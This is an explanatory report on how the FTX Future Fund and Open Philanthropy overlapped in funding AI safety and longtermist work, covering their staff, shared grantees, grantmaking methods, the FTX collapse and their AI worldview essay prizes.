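# The FTX Future Fund and Open Philanthropy: overlap, coordination and contrast

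## The two funders and the people who linked them

In 2022, Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund paid for much of the world's work on AI safety and on other risks to humanity's long-term future. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker in San Francisco, mainly advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025. The Future Fund was part of the charitable foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, and operated from February 2022 until FTX collapsed that November.

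Both funders had close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Both made longtermist grants, which aim to improve the long-run future. How many such grants a funder makes depends partly on its funding bar, the lowest value for money it will accept. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, wrote in November 2022 that the organisation had no crisp formalization of its bar. Staff worked from general guidance about which requests to fund generously, which to consider carefully and which to reject. The Future Fund also relied on regranting. It gave outside individuals budgets from which they recommended grants, and it normally approved their choices after a light check.

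### Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

Moskovitz and Tuna started Good Ventures in 2011, and Tuna left a reporting job at The Wall Street Journal to work on philanthropy full time. They had read Peter Singer's *The Life You Can Save* and promised to give away most of their money. Good Ventures then teamed up with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded. The joint effort began as GiveWell Labs, took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and began operating independently in 2017.

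Moskovitz and Tuna, the couple who provide most of the money Open Philanthropy directs, also help govern it. Tuna chairs the board, whose other members include Moskovitz, Karnofsky, Alexander Berger and Divesh Makan. Karnofsky and Berger were co-CEOs when FTX collapsed. The following July, Karnofsky (2023) announced on the board's behalf, in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*, that Berger, co-CEO since 2021, would run the organisation alone.

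Longtermism has only ever been part of Open Philanthropy's work. It also funds global health, scientific research, farm animal welfare and other causes. It chooses causes by their importance, their neglect by other funders and the chance that a philanthropist could make real progress on them. In November 2022 its longtermist programmes covered risks from advanced AI, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and the growth of the effective altruism community. By June 2025 Open Philanthropy had directed more than $4 billion in grants across all its causes, including over $650 million in 2024. Karnofsky expected the longtermist programmes to spend billions over the coming decades.

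Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025 as it widened the group of donors it serves. It had already run joint funds with other donors, such as the Lead Exposure Action Fund, launched in 2024 with partners including the Gates Foundation. It now divides its work into 13 funds, each pooling money from several donors. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund covers AI safety. Good Ventures remains its most important partner.

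### The Future Fund from launch to collapse

Bankman-Fried decided at the age of 20 to "earn to give", making as much money as he could to give it all to charity. He worked as a trader and then founded FTX. According to *FTX Foundation* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, his foundation launched a climate programme in July 2021 and a fellowship in the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters, that October. In February 2022 it added FTX Community, for global poverty, animal welfare and community outreach, and the Future Fund, for work on the long-term future.

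The Future Fund opened on 28 February 2022. Its team planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and "potentially a lot more" (FTX Future Fund, *Announcing the Future Fund*, 2022). The team wrote on the EA Forum that it could in principle deploy up to $1 billion that year (FTX Future Fund, 2022). That would have been roughly 50% more than Open Philanthropy directed to all its causes in 2024.

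Most of the money came from Bankman-Fried. Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made major contributions. Wang and Singh held senior posts at FTX, and Ellison held one at Alameda Research, the trading firm Bankman-Fried had started before FTX. The fund therefore depended on the success of one group of companies. Moskovitz and Tuna's giving also depended on a single fortune, but part of it was already in foundations, and Karnofsky said that shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, made up less of that fortune than some people assumed.

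The Future Fund was part of the FTX Foundation, and Nick Beckstead, who had come from Open Philanthropy, was chief executive of both. In comments under the launch post, a staff member at the University of California, Santa Cruz asked for the information needed to register the foundation as a sponsor. Someone writing for the university's Irvine campus reported that it could not confirm the foundation's tax-exempt status in the United States, and that without proof it could only submit proposals at its full overhead rate. The comments suggest that the fund began giving out money before it had made its legal status easy to check, though they don't prove anything improper.

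In its June update, the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, so it had passed its minimum for the year in under four months. It expected to make about $25 million more in grants soon. By 1 September it had committed over $160 million, not much more than the June total plus those expected grants, so its pace had apparently slowed over the summer. The EA Forum's *Future Fund* gives a lower figure of around $100 million, which may leave out money that the fund promised but never paid. All of these totals are far below $1 billion.

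FTX fell into a severe financial crisis in the second week of November, and the whole Future Fund team resigned in an open letter on Thursday 10 November. Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that the journalist Teddy Schleifer posted the letter on Twitter. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had paid for the fund. They thought many grants the fund had already committed would probably go unpaid. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for wire fraud and conspiracy.

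Karnofsky published a statement on 10 November. Asked whether the money Open Philanthropy directs had any exposure to FTX, he answered "No." Open Philanthropy nonetheless paused most new longtermist commitments while it worked out how the loss of the Future Fund affected its own bar for funding. Three days later, Karnofsky added that he now thought it very likely FTX had committed fraud.

### What the Future Fund paid for

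At launch, the Future Fund listed AI, catastrophic biological risk, better institutions, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism among its interests. The June update shows where the money had gone by mid-June.

| Area | Grants and investments | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | 61 | $34M |
| Biorisk and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | $30M |
| Artificial intelligence | 76 | $20M |
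| Other | 17 | $16M |
| Empowering exceptional people | 18 | $10M |
| Epistemic institutions (forecasting and the like) | 21 | $8M |
| Economic growth | 9 | $7M |
| Values and reflective processes | 13 | $3M |
| Great power relations | 6 | $2M |
| Research that can help us improve | 4 | $1M |
| Space governance | 7 | under $1M |

The top three rows correspond closely to Open Philanthropy's three longtermist programmes, though the labels will not match for every grant. Together these rows account for $84 million, or 64% of the money. Two of the table's totals need caution because a single item makes up much of each. A third of the biorisk total was a $10 million investment in HelixNano, a company developing a Covid-19 vaccine, and nearly all of "Other" was a $15 million grant to Longview Philanthropy, itself a longtermist grantmaker. Still, most of the Future Fund's money went to causes that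 Open Philanthropy was already funding.

AI received the most grants of any area but only 15% of the money. The average AI grant was about $260,000, compared with $1 million in biorisk. Many of the AI grants were small awards to individuals, such as $37,500 to Thomas Kwa for AI safety research.

Beyond the causes the two funders shared, the Future Fund covered more areas than Open Philanthropy's longtermist programmes. One reader of the launch post found it odd that the list included economic growth, since effective altruists had usually preferred to work on specific catastrophic risks. The fund replied that it had "a more robust interest" in neglected existential risks such as AI and biological threats, but that it also thought growth was good for the long run and wanted to see what people would propose. It added that its team disagreed about the order of priority.

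### Nick Beckstead and the Future Fund team

Beckstead, born in 1985, studied mathematics and philosophy at the University of Minnesota and earned a doctorate in philosophy at Rutgers. According to the EA Forum's biography of him, his dissertation is often credited as an important early contribution to longtermism. At Rutgers he also co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, and he promised to donate half of his after-tax income until retirement. He then became a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, a centre at Oxford University that studied existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term potential.

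Nick Beckstead joined Open Philanthropy in 2014 as one of its early employees and became a program officer, the person who finds and assesses grants in a field. He led the creation of its programmes in scientific research and effective altruism, and managed grants in machine learning for AI safety. By 2020 he oversaw a substantial part of Open Philanthropy's research and grantmaking on global catastrophic risks, according to the introduction to *Nick Beckstead fireside chat 2020* (2020). He left in November 2021 to run the FTX Foundation, three months before the Future Fund opened.

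After resigning, he stayed in AI policy. He became policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco. By February 2025 he had founded and was leading the Secure AI Project.

The launch team consisted of Beckstead and three people who came from elsewhere. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, was a founder of the effective altruism movement and a leading advocate of longtermism. Leopold Aschenbrenner had been valedictorian at Columbia University, according to Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund*, and later worked as a researcher at OpenAI and started a hedge fund. Ketan Ramakrishnan is a scholar of law and moral philosophy. The Berkman Klein Center's *Ketan Ramakrishnan* describes him as an associate professor at Yale Law School who works on subjects including torts and AI regulation.

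Avital Balwit joined full time in June 2022. She had studied political and social thought and cognitive science at the University of Virginia and won a Rhodes Scholarship. According to the University of Virginia's *Avital Balwit, UVA’s 55th Rhodes Scholar, Seeks to Prevent ‘Existential Risk’*, she planned to study at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Beckstead had once worked, and at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

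None of these four is known to have worked at Open Philanthropy. The June update mentions a job offer to one more person, who is not named. Users of LittleSis, an online database of powerful people, have also listed Ross Rheingans-Yoo under the FTX Foundation, but there is no sign of past work at Open Philanthropy there either. An undiscovered stint or consulting contract is possible, but on the available evidence only one senior person linked the staff of the two funders. The regrantors are somewhat less certain, because the Future Fund had more than 100 of them and did not publish a list, so some may have had ties to Open Philanthropy.

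Beckstead's habits probably had a large influence on the Future Fund's grantmaking, because he was the only experienced grantmaker on a team of four. He had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, much of it on the subjects the Future Fund prioritized, and he arrived knowing who was doing what and which proposals tended to be good. In its first open round, the team had more than 1,700 applications to consider, on top of everything else it was funding.

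There are traces of this in how the fund worked. When a university applicant asked about overheads, the fund said it would mimic Open Philanthropy's policy and cap indirect costs at 10% of direct costs. The staff-led grants, which the team found and assessed itself outside the open round and the regranting programme, are more telling. There were only 25 of them by June, but they came to about $73 million, or 55% of all the money. Their results had matched the team's expectations, which the FTX Future Fund called unsurprising, since such grants were "continuous with things that Nick had a lot of experience with at Open Philanthropy."

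His old job explains less about the fund's other work. The team's stated goal for 2022 was to test new ways of giving money away at scale, which did not include staff-led grants. It planned to keep making those grants "in the background" while focusing mostly on regranting, prizes and the search for new founders.

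## Shared grantees and the evidence of coordination

Beckstead knew Open Philanthropy's grantees well, so the Future Fund was likely to support some of the same groups. But shared grantees alone don't show that the two funders worked together. Funders overlap when they give to the same group, and coordinate when they consult each other or divide up the work. One depends on the other when its plans assume the other's money. The evidence for overlap in AI safety is good, while the evidence for coordination and dependence is weaker and takes more interpretation.

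### AI safety groups that both supported

The Future Fund published a database of its grants, and a copy survives as *ftx grants*. It has 112 entries, while the fund had reported 262 grants and investments by mid-June. Every entry is dated 27 July 2022, which can't be the true date of every grant. The fund's website also changed over time. In a comment under the launch post, a reader asked the fund why a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, still visible on 31 August, had since disappeared. The database is therefore good evidence for the grants it lists, but a grant's absence from it is only weak evidence that the fund never made that grant.

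The Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) are missing from it, so their FTX figures in the table come from other evidence. Open Philanthropy's amounts and dates come from its own grant records.

| Group | From the Future Fund or FTX | From Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $5M, by July 2022 | $5M, March 2022; $1.8M, December 2022 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $2M, by July 2022 | $4.5M, September 2022 |
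| Rethink Priorities | $700,000, by July 2022 | $2.7M, March 2022 |
| AI Impacts | $250,000, by July 2022 | $365,000, June 2022 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $100,000, by July 2022 | $4.6M in seven grants, February to November 2022 |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25M from the FTX Foundation, 2022 | $265,000, March 2022; $1.25M, November 2022 |
| Redwood Research | $6.6M promised in 2022, never paid | $9.4M, 2021; $10.7M, August 2022 |
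| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5M from FTX, May to September 2022 | $5.2M, November 2022 |

The FTX figure for the Center for AI Safety is the hardest to interpret. In October 2023, FTX's new management asked a bankruptcy court for permission to subpoena the Center. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that the motion put the transfers at $6.5 million or more, and PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* dates them to between May and September 2022. The Future Fund was active throughout those months and may well have been the source, but both reports describe the money only as FTX's or Bankman-Fried's. The payer is clearer for ARC, whose *Funding from FTX* (2022) identifies it as the FTX Foundation, the Future Fund's parent.

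Two other groups in the table are only partly AI safety organisations. Lightcone runs LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety research appears, and the Atlas Fellowship offered scholarships and a summer programme to high school students. Open Philanthropy counted its grants to both as effective altruism community growth, not as AI work.

Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit, received $5 million from the Future Fund, the largest AI safety grant in the database. But it is not in the table and doesn't appear among Open Philanthropy's AI grants for 2022.

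Open Philanthropy gave more than FTX to every group in the table except the Center for AI Safety. But before FTX collapsed in November 2022, Open Philanthropy had given ARC, a small research group, only $265,000, about a fifth of what ARC had received from the newer FTX Foundation.

The largest shared grantee was the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organization outside AI safety that runs conferences and supports student groups. The Future Fund gave it $13.9 million. Open Philanthropy gave it about $21.8 million in four grants during 2022, including $8.9 million for a coworking space in Harvard Square.

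### The two donors' stakes in Anthropic

Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, received far more FTX-linked money than any of these groups, but none of it was a Future Fund grant. *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Bankman-Fried's trading firm Alameda invested $500 million in Anthropic in October 2021 for a stake of about 13.56%. The Future Fund opened four months later, and by September 2022 it had committed about a third as much across all its causes. Counting the Anthropic investment with the fund's grants would make FTX's charitable support for AI safety look many times larger than it was.

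Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic first, joining the $124 million funding round that Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led in May 2021. The two funders' main donors backed the same AI company within about five months of each other. Both stakes were investments, not grants from Open Philanthropy or the Future Fund.

Prosecutors later found that Alameda's $500 million had come from FTX customers. The bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.34 billion. Huxiu estimated that they would have been worth more than $30 billion at the price range Anthropic proposed for its stock market listing in November 2026.

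### Signs of coordination

The most direct evidence of contact is at the end of the Future Fund's June 2022 update. The team thanked "colleagues at Open Philanthropy", along with other FTX staff, expert reviewers, regrantors and other collaborators, "whom we rely on extensively". So Open Philanthropy staff helped the fund in its first months. How they helped is unclear, because "extensively" applies to everyone on the list. Their help could have been anything from a regular exchange of grant assessments to a few phone calls between Beckstead and his former colleagues.

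The Future Fund's 10% cap on university overheads is weaker evidence of coordination than it may seem, because Open Philanthropy had already published its limit and the Future Fund could copy it without talking to anyone. Overheads are what a university adds to a project's direct costs to pay for things like buildings and administration. A commenter under the launch post put the usual rates at 25% to 40% or higher, and thought that universities would accept less from a donor who publicly declared a lower limit.

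Redwood Research is a more specific link between the two funders. When Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $9.42 million in 2021, Beckstead was the grant investigator, responsible for assessing the case. A year later the Future Fund, which he ran, promised Redwood $6.6 million, while Open Philanthropy gave it another $10.7 million over 18 months. It is not known whether the funders discussed their 2022 grants with each other, but they had little need to, because Beckstead had already assessed Redwood for Open Philanthropy.

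Some of the sums match closely, which could mean that the funders agreed to split a budget. The Atlas Fellowship is the best candidate. Each funder gave it $5 million for a summer programme and scholarships, with Open Philanthropy's grant going through the Centre for Effective Altruism. Both grants were in place by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship*. Non-trivial Pursuits, which helps students plan their careers, got $1 million from the Future Fund and $1.005 million from Open Philanthropy. The Prometheus Science Bowl, a student contest, got similar sums for different purposes. Open Philanthropy gave $97,500 for the contest, and the Future Fund gave $100,000 for a linked competition on a problem in AI alignment.

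Two funders can also give equal sums without any contact, for instance if a group sends both the same request. No entry in *ftx grants* describes a joint grant with Open Philanthropy. The fund did name a partner at least once, crediting Longview Philanthropy as co-recommender of a $900,000 blog prize. A formal agreement with Open Philanthropy to split Atlas's funding therefore seems unlikely, but an informal understanding is possible.

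ARC's two grants of $1.25 million probably match for a different reason, as Open Philanthropy's looks like a replacement for the FTX grant. Open Philanthropy awarded its grant in November 2022, the month FTX failed. By then, ARC had decided that the FTX money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and it wrote that it had "other supporters happy to fill our funding gap". However, Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* lists the purpose of Open Philanthropy's grant only as general support. By 2024, ARC had returned the FTX grant to the bankruptcy estate, less legal and administrative expenses.

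Open Philanthropy staff may also have served as regrantors or expert reviewers, but outsiders can't check because the Future Fund published neither list. When a forum user asked for the regrantors' names, others argued that publishing them would bring regrantors too many requests and help applicants game the system. Those are reasonable arguments, but the secrecy also hides any role Open Philanthropy's staff had in choosing the fund's grants.

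The evidence suggests that people at the two funders knew each other and sometimes talked. There is no sign that they planned to divide groups or causes between them. The table is some evidence against such a plan, since an agreed division by group should have produced fewer shared grantees.

### Plans that assumed the other funder's money

In *Did Open Phil shift funds away from longtermist causes*, an EA Forum user suspected more than informal contact, guessing that Open Philanthropy had moved money towards global health because FTX was funding longtermist work. The user's evidence was that the Future Fund launched in February 2022, the same month that Open Philanthropy was hiring a program officer for Global Health and Wellbeing, which the user assumed was a new programme.

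Another user replied that Open Philanthropy had made grants in global health and wellbeing long before then, and that its grants data showed no sign of a move away from longtermism when FTX arrived. If anything, the user added, Open Philanthropy could have moved towards longtermism in 2022.

Open Philanthropy's AI grants that year support the reply. They included $13.3 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in March, $14.5 million for alignment research on deep learning systems in April, and the $10.7 million for Redwood in August. A funder that was leaving AI safety to FTX probably would not have made these grants. Open Philanthropy might have expanded its longtermist giving even faster without the Future Fund, but the conjecture includes no evidence for that either.

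The statement that Karnofsky published for Open Philanthropy on 10 November is better evidence of dependence, though of a milder kind. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had no exposure to FTX, but that if the FTX Foundation stopped funding its grantees, Open Philanthropy would have to consider many more requests and fund a smaller share of them. That would mean raising a funding bar that had suited a field in which another funder paid for part of the work.

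That does not show that Open Philanthropy had counted on FTX, because any large funder gets more requests when another one disappears. Karnofsky had other reasons for raising the bar, including the growth of the longtermist community and a fall in available capital over the previous year, partly because of Meta's share price.

The Future Fund made a similar assumption. Before it began making staff-led grants, its team expected that the best of them "would largely get funded anyway". The team did not say who would fund them, but Open Philanthropy was the obvious candidate for grants of a million dollars or more. The fund could thus assume that others would probably fund its safest grants, which was one more reason to put its effort into new ways of giving.

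### Who looked into the donors

Open Philanthropy had no financial tie to FTX and so no formal duty to examine it. But Karnofsky had heard concerns about Bankman-Fried's honesty years earlier. He later wrote on the EA Forum that he had made some effort to understand them but had not spent much time on it, since Open Philanthropy had no relationship with Bankman-Fried or Alameda. What he heard was far less serious than what later emerged about FTX. The situation made him vaguely nervous and he discussed it privately, but he never concluded that he clearly ought to act in public.

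In March 2023, TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reported that, from 2018 onwards, people had also told other leaders of the movement that Bankman-Fried was unethical, duplicitous and negligent as head of Alameda. TIME's sources said leaders played down the warnings and took his money anyway.

Karnofsky did not respond to TIME's questions, and Bankman-Fried declined through a lawyer to answer them. The Centre for Effective Altruism did not explain why Bankman-Fried had left its board in 2019. Its parent organisation, Effective Ventures, declined to comment while an independent investigation was under way. Someone who had worked at Alameda later disputed part of the article, saying the story of a broken agreement over shares in the firm was probably more complicated than TIME had implied.

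MacAskill, who had helped launch the Future Fund, had already tweeted just after the collapse that he had trusted Bankman-Fried and that "if he lied and misused customer funds he betrayed me", according to Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018*. He had more reason than Karnofsky to ask hard questions, because he was helping to give the money away. TIME calculated that more than $33 million of the fund's grants, about a fifth of the total, went to organisations connected to MacAskill.

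These early warnings concerned Bankman-Fried's conduct at Alameda, and the first came before FTX existed. They were a reason to look closely at his later business, but not evidence that it was stealing from customers. There is no public evidence that either funder seriously investigated the other's donors.

Nathan Young, who had received a $182,000 Future Fund grant for a forecasting website, argued in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (2026) that Open Philanthropy should have set money aside to investigate both Bankman-Fried and its own donors, Moskovitz and Tuna. He conceded that this would have been awkward, but wrote that the failure to do it was hugely damaging. He suggested paying for partly adversarial investigations of today's funders, including Coefficient Giving, and invited investigative journalists to apply.

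Nobody answered the proposal directly in the first hours of the discussion, but Austin Chen, of the regranting platform Manifund, wrote in the same thread that the major errors around FTX's regranting were of omission rather than commission. That fits Young's complaint, though Chen did not endorse the remedy.

An investigation might not have worked. Professional investors such as Sequoia Capital and SoftBank invested in FTX and missed the fraud, although they had far more at stake and presumably better access to its books than a charity would. A charity's investigator would probably have missed the secret transfers of customer money too. Poor management might have been easier to spot. FTX's new chief executive, John J. Ray III, said after the bankruptcy that he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls, and basic questions about who kept the accounts and who could move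 money might have revealed some of these problems.

Checking Moskovitz and Tuna would have been different, since much of their fortune came from Facebook, a listed company that must publish audited accounts. The harder problem would have been independence, because Open Philanthropy would have been paying someone to investigate the couple who supplied most of its money and sat on its board.

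## Speed, method and appetite for risk

Neither funder seriously investigated the other's donors, but both examined their own applicants. The Future Fund usually took days or weeks to do this, while Open Philanthropy usually took months. The published figures exaggerate the difference because they cover different parts of the work.

### How a request moved through each funder

The Future Fund's open call gave applicants three weeks, from 28 February to 21 March 2022, to fill in a form. The team aimed to decide on most proposals within 14 days. It expected to approve a request for under $1 million within a week if it understood the project, liked it and saw no major downsides.

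Two people read each application. According to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022), first reviewers gave 20% of applications at least six out of ten, and the fund funded 18% of those. These were roughly 60 of the 69 applications it funded, so few succeeded without a high first score. The team decided on a large majority of applications in about two weeks and needed longer for about 12%.

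Beckstead (2022) described the other checks in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*. A staff member screened each grant for legal problems, bad publicity, interference with other grantmakers and harm to the effective altruism community. Technical experts reviewed it where relevant, a second staff member endorsed it, and someone else gave final approval. The team made rough cost-effectiveness estimates in only a minority of cases, when its members disagreed about a large grant or about whether to fund an area at all. More often they asked how fast a budget could sensibly grow, whether the project addressed a key problem and how concrete its plans were.

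Regrants went through a lighter check. The regrantor found the project and dealt with the recipient, and the fund then screened the recommendation for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. In one case a regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by a law student, Braden Leach, and offered to pay him to work on biosecurity policy. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down an expiring offer from a law firm.

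Open Philanthropy usually began with an hour's conversation instead of an application form. An investigator, often the program officer for the field, then spent one to three months working out the proposal with the potential grantee. Senior staff took another week or two to decide on the investigator's write-up. A funding partner such as Good Ventures then did its own legal checks, which typically took about a month. Investigations could take a week or less for grants that were small, urgent or to a familiar group, and six to nine months or more for complicated ones. Open Philanthropy published these timings alongside payment figures for 2023, so they are only a rough guide to 2022.

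The Future Fund's 72-hour period began after a regrantor had done most of the work, whereas Open Philanthropy's one to three months included that work. The timelines for open applications are easier to compare. The Open Philanthropy team that funds growth in the field of catastrophic risk later aimed to decide on most open applications within eight weeks, about four times as long as the Future Fund's target.

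Open Philanthropy also had ways to move faster. According to its *Our Grantmaking So Far*, a program officer could make up to 10% of their grants at their own discretion after an abbreviated check. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* mentions a grant that went from proposal to approval in three days. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* reports that in 2022 the longtermist programmes ran their own open calls, which found hundreds of grants to individuals and small projects.

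### Three channels for the Future Fund's money

The 262 grants and investments that the Future Fund had made by mid-June 2022 went out through three channels.

| Channel | Grants and investments | Amount | Share of money | Average size | Amount for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | 23% | $185,000 | $11M |
| Open call | 69 | $27M | 20% | $390,000 | $5M |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | 55% | $2.9M | $5M |

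More than half of the money went through the staff-led channel, the one closest to Beckstead's old job, but about three quarters of the roughly $20 million for AI went through regranting and the open call. Even without a single $5 million regrant to Ought, these two new channels supplied about two thirds of the remaining AI money. The Future Fund therefore differed from Open Philanthropy more in AI safety than in its grantmaking overall.

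Regranting was also more concentrated than one would expect from the number of regrantors. Their budgets ran from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and the fund had set aside over $100 million for the trial. By mid-June, more than half of the regrantors had made no grants, and 11 large regrants accounted for $23 million of the $31 million regranted.

The team thought it would otherwise have missed most of the regrants, but would probably have been happy to make about 80% of all regrants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. If that is right, the regrantors helped more by finding projects than by backing ones the team would have rejected.

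The open call did less well. The fund accepted only 4% of applications. It had hoped to attract technology founders from outside its usual circles, but most of the promising proposals came from effective altruists or people already working in its areas of interest. It had also asked for projects that could start small and grow, but some applicants requested tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Reviewing took about twice as long as planned. The team concluded that the call "went somewhat worse than expected", though it thought the return on its time and money was reasonable.

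One forum user commented on the update that three weeks was very little time for someone with a full-time job and no ties to the movement to develop a project. Another had only heard of the fund in mid-April, after the deadline. The short application window may therefore have undermined the fund's test of whether outsiders would apply.

Beckstead and colleagues preferred regranting partly because it took less than half as much of the team's time per dollar as the open call. That figure excludes the time of the regrantors, whom the fund paid according to the volume and quality of their grants.

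Open Philanthropy also tried delegating grantmaking in 2022, but to institutions. *Open Philanthropy's Regranting Challenge* (Berger, Oehlsen and Smith, 2022), published four weeks before the Future Fund opened, offered $150 million to outstanding programmes at other foundations working on health, economic development or climate change. Smith, Oehlsen and Berger (2023) named five winners the following January, including a Gates Foundation health programme that got $65 million. Open Philanthropy spent almost a year choosing a few experienced grantmakers, while the Future Fund recruited more than 100 part-time ones in just over a month.

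### Futility, harm and the funder's own money

A grant can achieve nothing, do harm, or lose its funding. The Future Fund and Open Philanthropy had similar attitudes to the risk that a grant would achieve nothing. They differed more in how they guarded against harm, and most in how secure their money was.

Karnofsky had explained Open Philanthropy's willingness to make grants that might achieve nothing in a 2016 essay on what it calls hits-based giving. This approach aims to maximize expected value, which means weighting the good each outcome would do by its probability. A $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths is then worth the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of preventing none. Karnofsky was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail because he suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of the good philanthropy does.

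The Future Fund accepted the same kind of gamble in its grants and also in its methods, calling its first year a set of "bold and decisive tests" of ways to give. The two funders differed more in how much they wanted to know before taking one. Karnofsky wanted staff to understand a field deeply, or to know and trust someone who did. He also wanted few people involved in each decision, because compromises tend to produce defensible grants instead of exceptional ones. Regranting also avoided committees, but it relied on a regrantor's local knowledge instead of a specialist's long study.

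Both funders considered the harm their projects might do. Karnofsky asked staff to imagine the worst plausible result of a project and use it to decide how long to look for counterarguments. Beckstead's team spent much of early 2022 adjusting the regranting programme to limit possible damage, and it screened every regrant. The team reported that few recommendations looked harmful, and that it might have turned down some good ones out of caution.

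But for regrants this screening was the fund's main check, and it usually took three days or less. A quick screen can catch an obvious legal problem or a reckless applicant, but it is probably worse at catching slow or indirect harm, such as safety research that also helps developers build more dangerous systems. Open Philanthropy's longer investigations gave staff more time to notice such problems, though there is no public comparison of how many harmful grants each funder made.

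The funders differed greatly in how secure their money was. The Future Fund vetted grantees and projects, but not whether FTX would still be able to pay. In May 2022 Peter Wildeford, commenting under Beckstead's post, asked whether it had been a mistake to put "FTX" so prominently in the fund's name, since a scandal at the company could hurt effective altruism. Nobody from the fund replied. Wildeford was worried about reputation, not unpaid grants, but he had seen how closely the fund's fate depended on the company's.

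Open Philanthropy also relied on one main fortune, but it planned to spread its longtermist spending over 20 to 50 years, and it had a long record of keeping its promises. Its funding partners have made over 99.5% of the more than 3,500 grants it has formally recommended to them. By committing so much money so quickly, the Future Fund exposed more people to the consequences of FTX's collapse, though its speed did not cause the collapse.

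### Two prizes for changing minds about AI

The two funders' methods are easier to compare because both offered prizes for essays that might change their views on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. The Future Fund defined AGI, roughly, as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or transform the world as profoundly as such a system would.

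The fund announced its contest in September 2022. It published Beckstead's own probabilities and offered money to anyone whose analysis moved them far enough.

| Question | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5M for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or a drastically worse future through loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
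| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize offered |

The fund also offered $200,000 prizes for work that became the standard reference or the standard critique on a question. At a minimum, it promised $50,000 each to the three most informative analyses and $15,000 each to at least three more.

The fund said that wrong beliefs about AI could also lead it to waste hundreds of millions of dollars. Large prizes would test the common complaint that experts could easily refute speculation about AI but couldn't be bothered to try. Since the fund was judging challenges to its own views, it arranged for a panel of superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, to review some entries. The panel could award prizes that the fund had wrongly withheld, but it could not force the fund to pay the full $500,000 or $1.5 million.

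FTX failed before the December deadline. Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably go unpaid, and the updated Future Fund announcement encouraged entrants to save their work for a contest that Open Philanthropy was planning for 2023.

In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) called the contest the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's. Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in six prizes: two of $50,000, two of $37,500 and two of $25,000. An anonymous panel of its staff judged the essays, giving two thirds of the weight to whether an essay changed a judge's beliefs and one third to whether it clarified the underlying concepts. An essay could win without changing anyone's central estimate, for instance by showing which research would be most useful next.

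The contest closed on 31 May 2023. On 29 September, Schukraft (2023) reported 135 entries and named the six winners in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. One of the two top essays argued that financial markets were not expecting transformative AI in the next 30 years. The other argued that human evolution gives no evidence that AI systems will suddenly become both far more capable and misaligned.

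The Future Fund's top prize was 30 times as large as Open Philanthropy's, but its guaranteed minimum was $195,000, slightly less than Open Philanthropy's total. Money above that minimum was for essays that changed Beckstead's mind a great deal. Under this hits-based design, most of the possible payout depended on unlikely successes. Open Philanthropy knew in advance what it would spend, and promised to reward the best entries whether or not any was a breakthrough.

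Open Philanthropy's judges also disagreed widely before they read any essays. Their estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to 50% for catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. The definitions differed slightly, but some judges seem to have already held views at or beyond the points where the Future Fund would have paid $500,000 to an outsider for persuading Beckstead, their former colleague.

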